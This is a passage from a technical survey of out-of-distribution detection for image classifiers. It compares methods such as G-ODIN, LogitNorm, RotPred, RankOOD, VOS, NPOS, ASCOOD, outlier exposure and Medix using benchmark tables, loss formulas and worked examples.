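| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

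RAS avoids the collapses but loses much of the gain on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 it hardly improves far-OOD detection over plain energy, as it raises AUROC by 2 to 3 points on textures and scenes but lowers it by about as much on the two digit datasets.

RAS also works differently from SCALE. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it slightly reduces the difference between the average energies of ID and foreign images, from 4.85 to 4.39. But it reduces the spread within each group by more (the standard deviation for ID images falls from 4.38 to 3.12), so the two groups overlap less.

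One can also apply the same replacement before computing a Mahalanobis distance, instead of the length normalization that Mahalanobis++ uses. With the network weights from Müller and Hein's tests, this lowered the average FPR95 from 24.3% to 22.1% on a ConvNeXt-B and from 38.9% to 37.6% on a Swin transformer.

Distance-based detectors still do better on ViT-B/16. VNS and RMDS++ beat MSP there by almost 7 points, though the test sets left out the Places images.

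## Changing the training without outliers: G-ODIN, LogitNorm and RankOOD

Several training methods reshape a classifier's logits and features using only ID data, without real or synthetic outliers. On small images, some of them beat every post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Far-OOD AUROC, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
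| Best post-hoc method in the comparison | 93.48 (ViM) | 82.92 (RMDS) | 93.90 (ASH) | 95.74 (ASH) |
| G-ODIN | 95.51 | 85.67 | 92.33 | 85.51 |
| LogitNorm | 96.74 | 81.53 | 93.04 | 91.54 |
| RotPred | 96.62 | 88.40 | 92.56 | 90.00 |
| RankOOD | 93.19 | 83.63 | 92.14 | not tested |

The RankOOD row comes from that method's own paper, which used the same test sets. The other rows come from OpenOOD.

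### G-ODIN: a divisor that depends on the input

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume the input belongs to one of its classes. If d stands for "the input is in-distribution", the classifier estimates

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x)

For an image far from the training data, the numerator might be 0.09 for the best class and the denominator 0.1. Either low value alone would suggest that the image is unfamiliar, but their ratio gives a confidence of 90%.

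G-ODIN builds this division into the network. The logit of class i becomes

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here hᵢ measures how well the image's features match class i. In the most robust version, it is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned vector for that class. The divisor g is a number between 0 and 1 that a small extra layer computes from the same features. The network trains on the logits fᵢ with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability. At test time the detector ignores g and flags an image if its largest hᵢ is low.

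Suppose one image has h = (0.9, 0.36, 0.18) and g = 0.18, and another has h = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and g = 0.1. Both get the logits (5, 2, 1), so MSP and energy each give both images the same score. But the maximum of h is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Hsu and colleagues argue that g can come to represent familiarity even though the network never sees an outlier. When a training image matches its class poorly, the network can still reduce its loss by making g small, and there is less pressure to do so when the match is good. They acknowledge that the formula encourages the intended split but does not guarantee it.

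G-ODIN also shifts the pixels slightly before scoring, as ODIN does. Hsu and colleagues tried six sizes for the shift and chose the one that gave ID validation images the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues list G-ODIN among methods whose settings were chosen on test data. Hsu and colleagues' description doesn't support that claim for OOD images, but they did use the same ID images for tuning and for the final comparison.

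In the original experiments, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 95.9%, compared with 78.1% for MSP and 89.9% for a Mahalanobis detector tuned without outliers. Several of the other test sets were the resized collections with artifacts. The method's far-OOD average on OpenOOD is lower, at 85.67%, but still 8 points above MSP's.

In a less-cited experiment from the same paper, G-ODIN evidently responded to an image's style much more than to its subject. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in several styles. G-ODIN detected quick line drawings of other classes with an AUROC of 97.4%, far above MSP's 80.5%, but it reached only 69.8% on photographs of other classes, below MSP's 75.1%. It also separated line drawings of the *known* classes from the photographs with an AUROC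 of 96.9%, although those drawings count as ID and flagging them would be a false alarm.

### LogitNorm: cross-entropy without the length

LogitNorm, which Wei, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes only the loss. It divides the logit vector z by its length before applying softmax:

L(z, y) = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (τ‖z‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class and τ is a small constant. The argument for this loss is that ordinary cross-entropy makes the network overconfident, because lengthening the logit vector lowers the loss even after the network has classified an image correctly.

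A network might output the logits (5, 2, 1) for a photograph of a cat. As a vector, they have length √30, or about 5.48. The table shows what happens when the network multiplies all three logits by the same factor, with τ = 0.2 for LogitNorm.

| Logits | Length | Softmax confidence | Ordinary loss | LogitNorm confidence | LogitNorm loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 2, 1 | 5.48 | 93.6% | 0.066 | 91.7% | 0.087 |
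| 10, 4, 2 | 10.95 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 91.7% | 0.087 |
| 50, 20, 10 | 54.77 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 91.7% | 0.087 |

Under the ordinary loss, the network can lower its loss by stretching the vector, without getting any better at recognizing cats. Under LogitNorm, stretching has no effect, because the normalized vector is (0.91, 0.37, 0.18) in all three rows. The network can reduce its loss only by changing the vector's direction to raise the cat logit relative to the others. The best direction, proportional to (2, −1, −1), gives the maximum confidence of 99.6%. With 1,000 classes and τ = 0.2, the maximum would be only 13%, so τ has to be smaller when there are many classes.

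LogitNorm has no score of its own, so users still need to run MSP or another post-hoc detector on the retrained network. In OpenOOD's comparison, it has the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-10, though its lead over RotPred is well within the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 81.53%, with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, which is slightly below RMDS, KNN and ViM, none of which require retraining.

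### RotPred: guessing which way up the image is

Rotation prediction gives the network a second task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues proposed it for outlier detection in 2019. During training, the network sees each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output layer has to name the rotation. The loss is

L = L_class + λ · L_rotation

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The rotation labels cost nothing, since the software creates them when it turns the image.

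At test time the detector rotates the new image in the same four ways. It treats the image as suspicious if the network is unsure of its class or predicts the rotations badly. A network trained on animals and vehicles has learned that legs and wheels belong at the bottom, but this hardly helps it predict the rotation of a close-up of woven cloth, which may look the same all four ways up. Predicting rotations should also push the network to learn more varied features, because it has to encode where the parts of an object are.

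RotPred's 88.40% on CIFAR-100 (standard deviation 0.13) is 5.5 points above the best post-hoc result. No other method without outliers in the comparison leads by as much on any of the four far-OOD benchmarks. The test sets may suit it unusually well, since one of the four sets contains textures and two contain digits, whose orientation the network never learned. RotPred is also slow, because it processes several rotated copies of each image.

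RotPred does less well in *BootOOD* (2025), a paper on another detector, which reports a far-OOD AUROC of 94.70% on CIFAR-10. The RotPred network there has an ID accuracy of 80.19%, compared with 95.35% in OpenOOD. The KNN results in the two sources nearly agree, so the difference probably comes from how the RotPred network was trained. A weak retraining run makes a training method look worse than it is, which isn't a risk when comparing post-hoc methods that share one classifier.

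### RankOOD: the order of the other classes

When a classifier recognizes a cat, it usually ranks the other classes in a similar order, for example with dog second and truck last. An image unlike the training data may get a high score for cat by accident, but the other classes are then less likely to follow in the usual order. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, trains the network to make this order more reliable.

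RankOOD starts with an ordinary trained classifier and counts, for each class, how often every other class appears at each rank. In the paper's example, among 100 correctly classified images of class 2, class 1 ranks second 80 times, class 3 ranks third 75 times and class 4 ranks last 80 times, so the canonical ranking for class 2 is 2, 1, 3, 4. When the counts conflict, an optimizer picks the ranking with the highest total frequency.

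A second round of training then teaches a network these rankings. Its loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a ranking π of K classes the probability

P(π | z) = ∏ᵢ exp(z_π(i)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(z_π(j))

with i running from 1 to K. The first factor is the ordinary softmax probability of the top class. The second is the probability of the next class after removing the top one, and so on down the list. The full loss is cross-entropy plus α times −log P(π | z), where α balances the two. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the ranking includes only the top ten and bottom ten classes.

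Suppose the canonical ranking is cat, dog, horse. A photograph with the logits (5, 2, 1) follows it, and the ranking's probability is 0.936 × 0.731, or 68%. A patch of fabric with the logits (5, 1, 2) swaps dog and horse, so the probability falls to 0.936 × 0.269, or 25%. The two images have the same MSP and energy.

RankOOD's own score is more elaborate than this probability. It penalizes misplaced classes, compares the logits with typical values at each rank, and combines the ranks using weights fitted on validation data to separate ID images from OOD ones. The method therefore trains without real outliers but uses them for tuning. This reliance on outliers matters less than it did for the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, because standard scores such as energy perform about as well as RankOOD's own score on the retrained network.

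RankOOD's headline result is in near-OOD detection, where it lowered the FPR95 from 52.30% for outlier exposure to 50.05%, a relative reduction of 4.3%. The paper calls this benchmark TinyImageNet, but the test sets and baseline figures are those of ImageNet-200, a different dataset.

### Who leads RankOOD's far-OOD table

The supplement to *RankOOD* averages far-OOD results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Two older methods lead these averages, G-ODIN on AUROC and LogitNorm on FPR95.

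| Average of three benchmarks, far-OOD | AUROC, % | FPR95, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-ODIN | 91.17 | 31.44 |
| LogitNorm | 90.44 | 31.18 |
| RankOOD | 89.65 | 32.04 |
| KNN | 89.51 | 35.06 |
| CRAFT | 88.95 | 34.64 |
| MSP | 86.21 | 41.95 |

CRAFT, an earlier method from the same group, fine-tunes a trained classifier to sharpen its class rankings. RankOOD improves on CRAFT overall, though not on CIFAR-10.

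The table omits RotPred, though the paper describes it among related work. RotPred's three OpenOOD results average 92.53%, which would put it first. The table also omits NPOS, which trains on synthetic outliers and averages 90.28%. With both included, RankOOD would be fifth by AUROC instead of third.

RankOOD also trained its networks for longer, with 500 passes through the data for CIFAR and 300 for ImageNet-200, compared with 100 for OpenOOD's standard networks. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reran RankOOD with 100 passes, using the LogitGap score, which is the largest logit minus the average of the others.

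| Far-OOD FPR95 / ID accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 41.7 / 95.1 | 55.2 / 77.3 | 32.9 / 86.4 |
| RankOOD | 23.6 / 94.1 | 58.2 / 72.3 | 31.3 / 84.7 |
| Self-distillation | 20.0 / 94.9 | 53.8 / 77.5 | 28.7 / 86.6 |
| PL-KD | 19.1 / 94.7 | 53.0 / 77.6 | 29.1 / 87.5 |
| LogitNorm | 13.7 / 94.4 | 54.7 / 75.8 | not tested |

RankOOD still helps a lot on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it now does worse than ordinary training. The original paper reported an FPR95 of 47.44% on CIFAR-100. The difference must come from the longer training, the original score or both.

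### What retraining costs in accuracy

Retraining replaces the classifier, and the new one may classify in-distribution (ID) images less accurately. On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN has an ID accuracy of 74.46%, compared with 77.25% for the standard network. Its accuracy is also lower by 1.8 points on ImageNet-200 and 1.3 points on ImageNet-1K.

Hsu and colleagues had seen the same problem. Their ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.5% to 75.8%, and they suspected that the divisor lets the network reduce its loss without improving the match between image and class. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, reduced the fall in accuracy to one percentage point but made the cosine version worse at detecting outliers.

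LogitNorm and RotPred lose less accuracy, at most about 1.2 points on any OpenOOD benchmark, and RotPred matches the standard network on ImageNet-200. CSI, a contrastive method, loses far more accuracy, reaching only 61.60% on CIFAR-100, and its far-OOD AUROC was below that of MSP. A system could keep the old classifier for its predictions and use the retrained network only as a detector, but it would have to run two networks on every image.

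RankOOD's five-point loss on CIFAR-100 fairly clearly comes from teaching the network the same ranking for every image of a class. *Mining the Shadows* describes an Afghan hound that RankOOD misclassifies as a Yorkshire terrier. The network then ranks the remaining classes in the typical order for Yorkshire terriers, and because its confidence is low, the detector also flags the dog as OOD.

PL-KD, the replacement proposed in that paper, gives each image its own target: the class probabilities from an ordinary trained network, the teacher. The new network learns to match these probabilities, then those that remain after removing one class, then another. Unlike a fixed ranking, this preserves information about which classes have nearly equal probabilities.

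PL-KD recovers the lost accuracy, but plain self-distillation, which trains the new network only to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, gives most of the same improvement in detection. Their far-OOD FPR95 differs by less than a point on all three benchmarks, and plain distillation is slightly better on ImageNet-200, so the ranking part of the loss adds little to far-OOD detection. LogitNorm remains well ahead of both on CIFAR-10. Adding PL-KD to LogitNorm lowers its CIFAR-10 FPR95 only from 13.7% to 13.2%, but raises its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.8% to 77.7%.

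Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why distillation might help. In a simplified linear model, they show that a foreign image reverses the usual order of the non-winning classes on average. Noise can hide this reversal, and distillation makes it stand out more. The proof assumes that a foreign image has features specific to one class but none of the features that related classes share. This is plausible for a texture that happens to resemble fur, but much less so for an unfamiliar breed of dog.

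### Why the lead disappears on ImageNet

On ImageNet-1K, the best training methods in OpenOOD's comparison score well below ASH's 95.74%. CIDER, which trains the features without a final classification layer, reaches 92.18%, and LogitNorm reaches 91.54%.

Yet LogitNorm's gain over MSP does not shrink between CIFAR-10 (6.0 points) and ImageNet-1K (6.3 points), and RotPred's falls only from 5.9 to 4.8. The best post-hoc method's gain over MSP, meanwhile, grows from 2.8 points to 10.5. Explaining why LogitNorm and RotPred fall behind on ImageNet-1K therefore depends largely on explaining why activation shaping works so well on ResNet-50.

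G-ODIN's gain nearly disappears, falling from 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 on ImageNet-1K. The DomainNet experiment suggests that this is because CIFAR's far-OOD sets include digits, which look nothing like CIFAR photographs, whereas two of the three ImageNet sets contain ordinary photographs of other subjects. With ImageNet-200, the results on individual test sets fit this explanation, since G-ODIN beats MSP by 5.3 points on textures but by only 0.3 on iNaturalist and 0.9 on OpenImage-O. The number of classes may also matter. Hsu and colleagues listed it and the amount of training data among the main factors in how well detectors work.

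Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training may need larger networks or more time. Their ImageNet-1K experiments can't settle this, because they fine-tuned the standard ResNet-50 for just 30 passes at a low learning rate when the original researchers had released no trained network. A new loss has less chance to shape a network already trained with ordinary cross-entropy. But fine-tuning can't fully explain the small gains, because on ImageNet-200 the networks had the full 100 passes and LogitNorm still beat MSP by only 2.9 points.

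The RankOOD paper reports no ImageNet-1K detection results, and a proper test would take a lot of compute. Its supplement reports 6,856 seconds of GPU time for one pass through ImageNet-1K, so the 300 passes used for ImageNet-200 would take about 24 days. Finding the canonical rankings with the exact optimizer would add another 16 days, although a greedy shortcut reduces this step to a few minutes.

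## Training on invented outliers: VOS, NPOS and ASCOOD

Some methods train a classifier on synthetic outliers, made either from the training data or with an image generator. This is meant to give the benefit of outlier exposure (OE) without collecting real outlier images. One such method, NPOS, has the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 in OpenOOD's main table, at 94.49%. OE, which trains on real outliers, reaches 89.02%, slightly below MSP's 90.13%.

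### How a classifier learns from outliers

OE adds one term to the usual cross-entropy loss. For a training image x of class y, an outlier x̃ and K classes, the loss is

L = −log p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x̃)

where λ sets the weight of the outlier term. That term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the outlier. Its gradient with respect to the outlier's k-th logit is λ(pₖ − 1/K). Suppose λ is 1 and a patch of fabric gets 93.6% cat, 4.7% dog and 1.7% horse. Training then pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.60 and the other two up with strengths of 0.29 and 0.32. The push fades as the three probabilities approach one third.

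Nothing in this loss depends on where x̃ comes from, so it works equally well with photographs, damaged training images and generated pictures.

VOS uses a different loss, which acts on the energy score. A small extra network φ turns the energy E into a probability that the input is ID:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(x))))

VOS then adds β[−log q(x) − log(1 − q(v))] to the cross-entropy, where v is an outlier and β is a weight. At test time, q is the detection score. The extra term constrains the level of the energy, at least for inputs that resemble the outliers, whereas ordinary training leaves it undetermined.

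### Outliers in feature space: VOS and NPOS

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was designed for object detectors, such as one in a driving system that encounters a moose. It stores the 1,000 most recent feature vectors of each class and fits the same class Gaussians to them as the Mahalanobis detector. It then draws 10,000 vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least probable one as an outlier. The loss requires only logits, which the output layer can compute directly from this vector, so VOS never generates an image.

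These outliers lie only slightly outside the thin shell that contains nearly all the draws. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the least probable of 10,000 draws would be about 12% farther from the class mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than a typical draw. Its direction is also random, whereas images of house numbers or textures may shift the features in specific directions.

On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs labeled with 20 kinds of object, the energy score without training on outliers had an AUROC of 83.69% against foreign objects from another collection. Training on Gaussian noise in feature space raised it to 85.98%, and VOS raised it to 88.70%. Training on images from a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, gave 83.67%, no better than using no outliers. VOS came close to OE with real photographs, which reached 90.18% in this test.

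On CIFAR-10, VOS fell much further short of training with real outliers. Du and colleagues lowered the average FPR95 from 33.01% for plain energy to 24.87%. Liu and colleagues had used real outliers to lower it from the same baseline to 3.32%.

Most of the gain disappeared in the OpenOOD retest by Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, VOS has a far-OOD AUROC of 90.83%, against 91.21% for energy on an ordinary network. The two are nearly level on ImageNet-200 (91.00% and 90.86%), and VOS has a noticeable lead only on CIFAR-100, with 81.32% against 79.77%.

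*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS, 2023) generates outliers without fitting Gaussians. It measures how far each training feature is from its k-th nearest neighbour and picks the most isolated features, assuming they lie at the edge of the data. It adds random noise to these features to create candidate outliers, then keeps the candidates farthest from the training features by the same measure.

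Suppose each feature vector is a single number, the training features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and k is 1. The feature at 7 is the most isolated, since its nearest neighbour is 4 away. Adding noise of −5, −3 and +2 to it gives candidates at 2, 4 and 9, which are 0, 1 and 2 away from the nearest training feature. NPOS keeps the candidate at 9 because it is the farthest.

The last step only ranks the candidates, so it returns some even if none of them is isolated. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS for classifiers that learn new classes over time, points out that these outliers can lie among the training samples. The classifier would then learn to treat familiar inputs as outliers.

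NPOS scores 94.49% on ImageNet-200, ahead of ASH's 93.90%. The gap is larger than the variation between runs, as the standard deviations over three runs are 0.07 and 0.27 points. ASH reaches a higher 95.01% on a network trained with PixMix, an augmentation method. It is also unclear how much the outliers contribute to NPOS's score. NPOS and CIDER both train their features without a final classification layer, and CIDER reaches 90.66% without any outliers. The difference suggests that the outliers help, but the two methods differ in other ways too. On the near-OOD sets, NPOS falls to 79.40%, below MSP's 83.34%.

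Zhang and colleagues did not have the compute to run VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K, so neither has a result on the benchmark where activation shaping does best.

### Damaging the training images: ASCOOD

Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers from whole images. His method, ASCOOD, damages the object in a training photograph and leaves the background mostly alone. It computes the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel value, which tends to be largest on the object, and usually keeps only the largest 10% or so of its entries. The outlier is

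x̃ = x + αG

Adding the gradient with a large α makes the object unrecognizable. But the change is in the direction that raises the correct class's logit, so the classifier may stay confident, and it learns more from a confident mistake. Subtracting the gradient destroys the object just as well but lowers the logit. In a test with car models absent from training, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.86%, compared with 86.27% for subtracting it.

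ASCOOD trains with the OE loss. Regmi writes the outlier term as a divergence in the opposite direction, but his gradient matches the form given above. ASCOOD also standardizes each feature vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation. All feature vectors then have the same length, so the network can't raise its confidence by making them longer, much as with LogitNorm.

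The results on CIFAR do not come from adding gradients. According to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the final version for CIFAR-10 shuffles a random 20% of the pixels, and the one for CIFAR-100 shuffles the 10% with the largest gradients. The supplement compares several recipes, each at its best setting:

| Outlier recipe (AUROC, %, average of five foreign sets) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
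| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the gradient | 98.00 | 88.31 |
| Add Gaussian noise | 98.10 | 88.33 |
| Shuffle all pixels | 97.78 | 89.85 |
| Shuffle a random part of the pixels | 98.32 | 90.23 |
| Shuffle the pixels with the largest gradients | 98.31 | 91.35 |

On CIFAR-10, plain noise works about as well as any other recipe for inventing outliers. Hein and colleagues had already trained on smoothed noise and shuffled pixels in 2018, and their ACET reached 98.1% against house numbers, close to ASCOOD's 98.61%. Targeting the object helps more on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the recipe Regmi adopted also had the best test result, so the headline figures may be slightly too high.

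One of the five foreign sets, the scene collection iSUN, is not in OpenOOD, and ASCOOD detects it almost perfectly. On the four sets that OpenOOD uses, ASCOOD averages 97.95% for CIFAR-10 and 89.35% for CIFAR-100. It still beats LogitNorm's 96.74% for CIFAR-10 and RotPred's 88.40% for CIFAR-100, but its lead over RotPred shrinks from about three points to one.

Feature normalization alone could account for most of ASCOOD's success on CIFAR-10, though probably not on CIFAR-100. T2FNorm, which normalizes features during training and uses no outliers, reaches 96.98% on CIFAR-10 and 82.73% on CIFAR-100. The outliers and the normalization also interact. When Regmi kept the outliers on CIFAR-100 but only divided each feature vector by its length, the five-set average fell from 91.35% to 85.26%.

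ASCOOD lowers accuracy only slightly, from 95.06% to 94.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.25% to 76.63% on CIFAR-100. However, it uses validation outliers to tune the detection score, as OpenOOD allows.

### Backgrounds as outliers

Other methods treat the background of a training image as the outlier. Kirby and BackMix cut out the object and fill the hole by inpainting. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the background from the network's features instead, without editing the image. Before a convolutional network averages its features, it has a separate feature vector for each region of the image, for instance 49 in a 7 × 7 grid. The method applies the output layer to each vector and counts the region as background if the correct class gets a probability below a threshold δ (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

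Fine-tuning then adds a penalty for long background vectors,

max(‖z‖ − μ, 0)

averaged over all background regions, where μ is the length they tolerate. Short vectors tend to produce small logits and therefore high energy. A foreign photograph with similar leaves or branches behind its subject should then look more suspicious. Ye and colleagues report state-of-the-art results, but their CIFAR test sets include one of the resized collections with artifacts. The reasoning also applies better to photographs of scenes than to handwritten digits, which share no background with CIFAR.

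The clearest success for outliers of this kind is on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Water birds mostly appear on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The foreign test images are landscapes with no bird. MSP has an AUROC of 77.18%, OE trained on photographs of cars has 92.63%, and ASCOOD has 97.48%. But ASCOOD makes its outliers entirely from ID data by destroying the bird and keeping the background, so it trains on images almost exactly like those in the test.

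### Outliers drawn by diffusion models

Dream-OOD, by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), uses the idea behind VOS to generate outlier images. It first trains an image encoder so that the features of ID images align with the text representations of their class names. It then samples improbable points around each class in this feature space, and a text-to-image diffusion model turns them into images. The classifier trains on these images as outliers.

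Its successor *BOOD* selects ID features that need only a small push to change the predicted class, moves them across the decision boundary along the gradient, and then uses the diffusion model to turn them into images. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise object that many synthetic outliers are too far from the ID data for a model to learn subtle distinctions from them. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a multimodal language model to guide image generation. All three methods aim to generate outliers close to the ID classes, which should help most with near-OOD inputs.

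Regmi compared Dream-OOD with ASCOOD on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, using the energy score for both. Averaged over OpenOOD's three far-OOD sets for ImageNet, ASCOOD reached 94.02%, Dream-OOD 90.35% and MSP 88.80%. SCALE reached 92.35% without retraining. Dream-OOD was slightly ahead of ASCOOD on iNaturalist (96.09% against 95.73%) but far behind on textures (84.79% against 94.40%). A generator guided by class names probably produces images of objects and scenes much more often than bare surfaces.

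Diffusion-based synthesis also takes many steps and often needs careful prompting, as Regmi (2024) notes in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, an earlier version of the ASCOOD paper. ASCOOD instead makes its outliers during training, like ordinary data augmentation. Regmi adds that a generator is of limited use in fields its training data barely covers.

### Why real outliers sometimes fail

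Real outliers do not guarantee a better detector. The table shows far-OOD results on OpenOOD's test sets. The ASCOOD row and the second OE row exclude iSUN. The last row is a variant of OE from *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Far-OOD AUROC, % | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | none | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 |
| VOS | synthetic | 90.83 | 81.32 | 91.00 |
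| ASCOOD | synthetic | 97.95 | 89.35 | not tested |
| OE, OpenOOD's result | real | 96.00 | 81.41 | 89.02 |
| OE, Regmi's retraining | real | 95.07 | 86.71 | not tested |
| AOE | real | 97.04 | 86.04 | 89.24 |

OE's near-OOD results are much stronger. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 88.30%, 8 points above MSP and the best in OpenOOD's table. Its outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks are photographs from 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test sets, but the photographs closely resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test images are similar to them.

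This is unsurprising, because the loss requires equal probabilities only on the outliers used in training. A network can meet that requirement by learning whatever features separate those photographs from the ID classes, and those features may not help it detect digits or woven cloth.

Similarity does not fully explain the results, however. In Regmi's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Tiny ImageNet outliers detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.13% but handwritten digits with only 86.43%. It scored 97.01% on scenes from Places365 but 83.81% on scenes from iSUN. With CIFAR-100, handwritten digits had the best result and Places365 the worst. This pattern would be hard to predict from how the pictures look. Regmi's CIFAR-100 figure is also 5 points higher than OpenOOD's, possibly because he trained OE from scratch, which he says OpenOOD did not.

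On ImageNet-200 the outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, some of them similar to the 200, such as other breeds of dog. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on those similar classes may also lower its confidence on its own classes. That trade-off would be reasonable for near-OOD detection, where OE beats MSP by 1.5 points, but it helps little with detecting textures. This explanation is a guess, though the small drop in ID accuracy, from 86.37% to 85.82%, fits it.

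Wan and colleagues blame the equal probabilities. A school bus is not one of the classes cat, dog and truck, but it does look more like a truck than a cat, and OE forces the network to ignore that. AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is learned during training and stays between 1 and 10. If the bus has logits of 5 for truck, 2 for dog and 1 for cat, the network assigns truck a probability of 94%. With T = 5, the target becomes 50% truck, 27% dog and 22% cat. At T = 1, the target would equal the prediction, so the network would learn nothing from it. An infinite T would give OE's uniform target.

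The gain is large on CIFAR-100, from 81.41% to 86.04%. A fixed temperature of 4.5 did nearly as well on average (85.48%), but its standard deviation across runs was 3.89 points, compared with 0.38 for the learned temperature. On ImageNet-200, AOE still has a lower AUROC than MSP, although its FPR95 is slightly better (33.08% against 35.43%).

AOE changes what the network learns about each outlier, but not which outliers it sees. Two older methods in the same comparison, DOE and DAL, change the outliers themselves. DOE transforms them into harder ones, and DAL searches near them for the worst case. Their AUROCs on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-200 are 88.24% and 88.55%. None of the methods with real outliers that Wan and colleagues tested on ImageNet-200 has a higher far-OOD AUROC than MSP, while LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, has 93.31%.

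### Does a generated image count as real?

Dream-OOD never shows its classifier a real outlier photograph. But Ye and colleagues describe such methods as relying on generators like Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge number of captioned web images. Stable Diffusion can draw things outside the ID classes because its training data included real photographs of similar things.

Dream-OOD satisfies the rule against real outliers if the rule is meant to spare engineers the work of collecting and cleaning foreign images, but breaks it if the rule is meant to test how a detector handles inputs that nobody could have shown it beforehand. The second purpose matters more for judging claims about unfamiliar inputs. It suggests checking whether a method would still work if the ID training set were the only data in existence. VOS, NPOS and the CIFAR versions of ASCOOD pass this check, but Dream-OOD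 fails it, and large pretrained classifiers raise the same problem.

ASCOOD only partly avoids external data. Regmi asks whether one can train a detector "without requiring any external data at all", but his networks for birds, faces, cars and aircraft all start from ImageNet weights, so they had already trained on many photographs from outside those datasets before he made any synthetic outliers.

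### Unlabelled data from deployment

A deployed classifier receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, some of which may be out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) train a detector on such a stream without knowing which images are OOD. They model the stream as a mixture in which a share π of the images is OOD.

Medix first trains an ordinary classifier and averages the gradient of its loss over the labeled ID images. It then computes a gradient for each unlabeled image, using the predicted class as its label, and takes the median gradient for each network weight. Out-of-distribution images shift the median away from the ID average. The method removes the images whose absence brings the median closest to that average, and repeats this until the improvement is negligible. The removed images become the outliers for a separate detector.

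For a single weight, suppose the ID average is 0 and five unlabelled images have gradients of −1, 0, 1, 6 and 8. The median is 1. Removing either the image at 6 or the one at 8 lowers it to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0. A value slightly above the median shifts it as much as an extreme one does, so the method has to rely on the pattern over many weights.

Abbas and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the share of ID images that an ideal version of this filter removes by mistake. For a large stream, the limit approaches π/(1 − π), where π is the share of foreign images, or about 11% if a tenth of the images are foreign. But the ideal filter keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images in the stream, so even if it kept every foreign image, it would remove only one ID image for each, which is the same 11%. The limit is therefore almost no evidence of how well the filter separates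 the two kinds.

Medix improved the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 40.98% over KNN+, a version of the nearest-neighbour detector that trains on ID data alone. Its lead over WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled data, was only 1.32% on CIFAR-100 and 2.60% on CIFAR-10, so most of the advantage over KNN+ seems to come from access to the stream. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data but keeps all the images, giving more weight to those that are probably foreign and updating the weights during training.

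These images are real outliers. They are unlabeled, but the detector still trains on the same kind of foreign input it will meet later. This is the most favorable situation for outlier training, so a comparison with KNN+ or VOS is uneven. The detector also needs enough outliers to learn from. If one input in a thousand is foreign, a sample of 50,000 contains only about 50.

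## Detectors built on CLIP and other pretrained models

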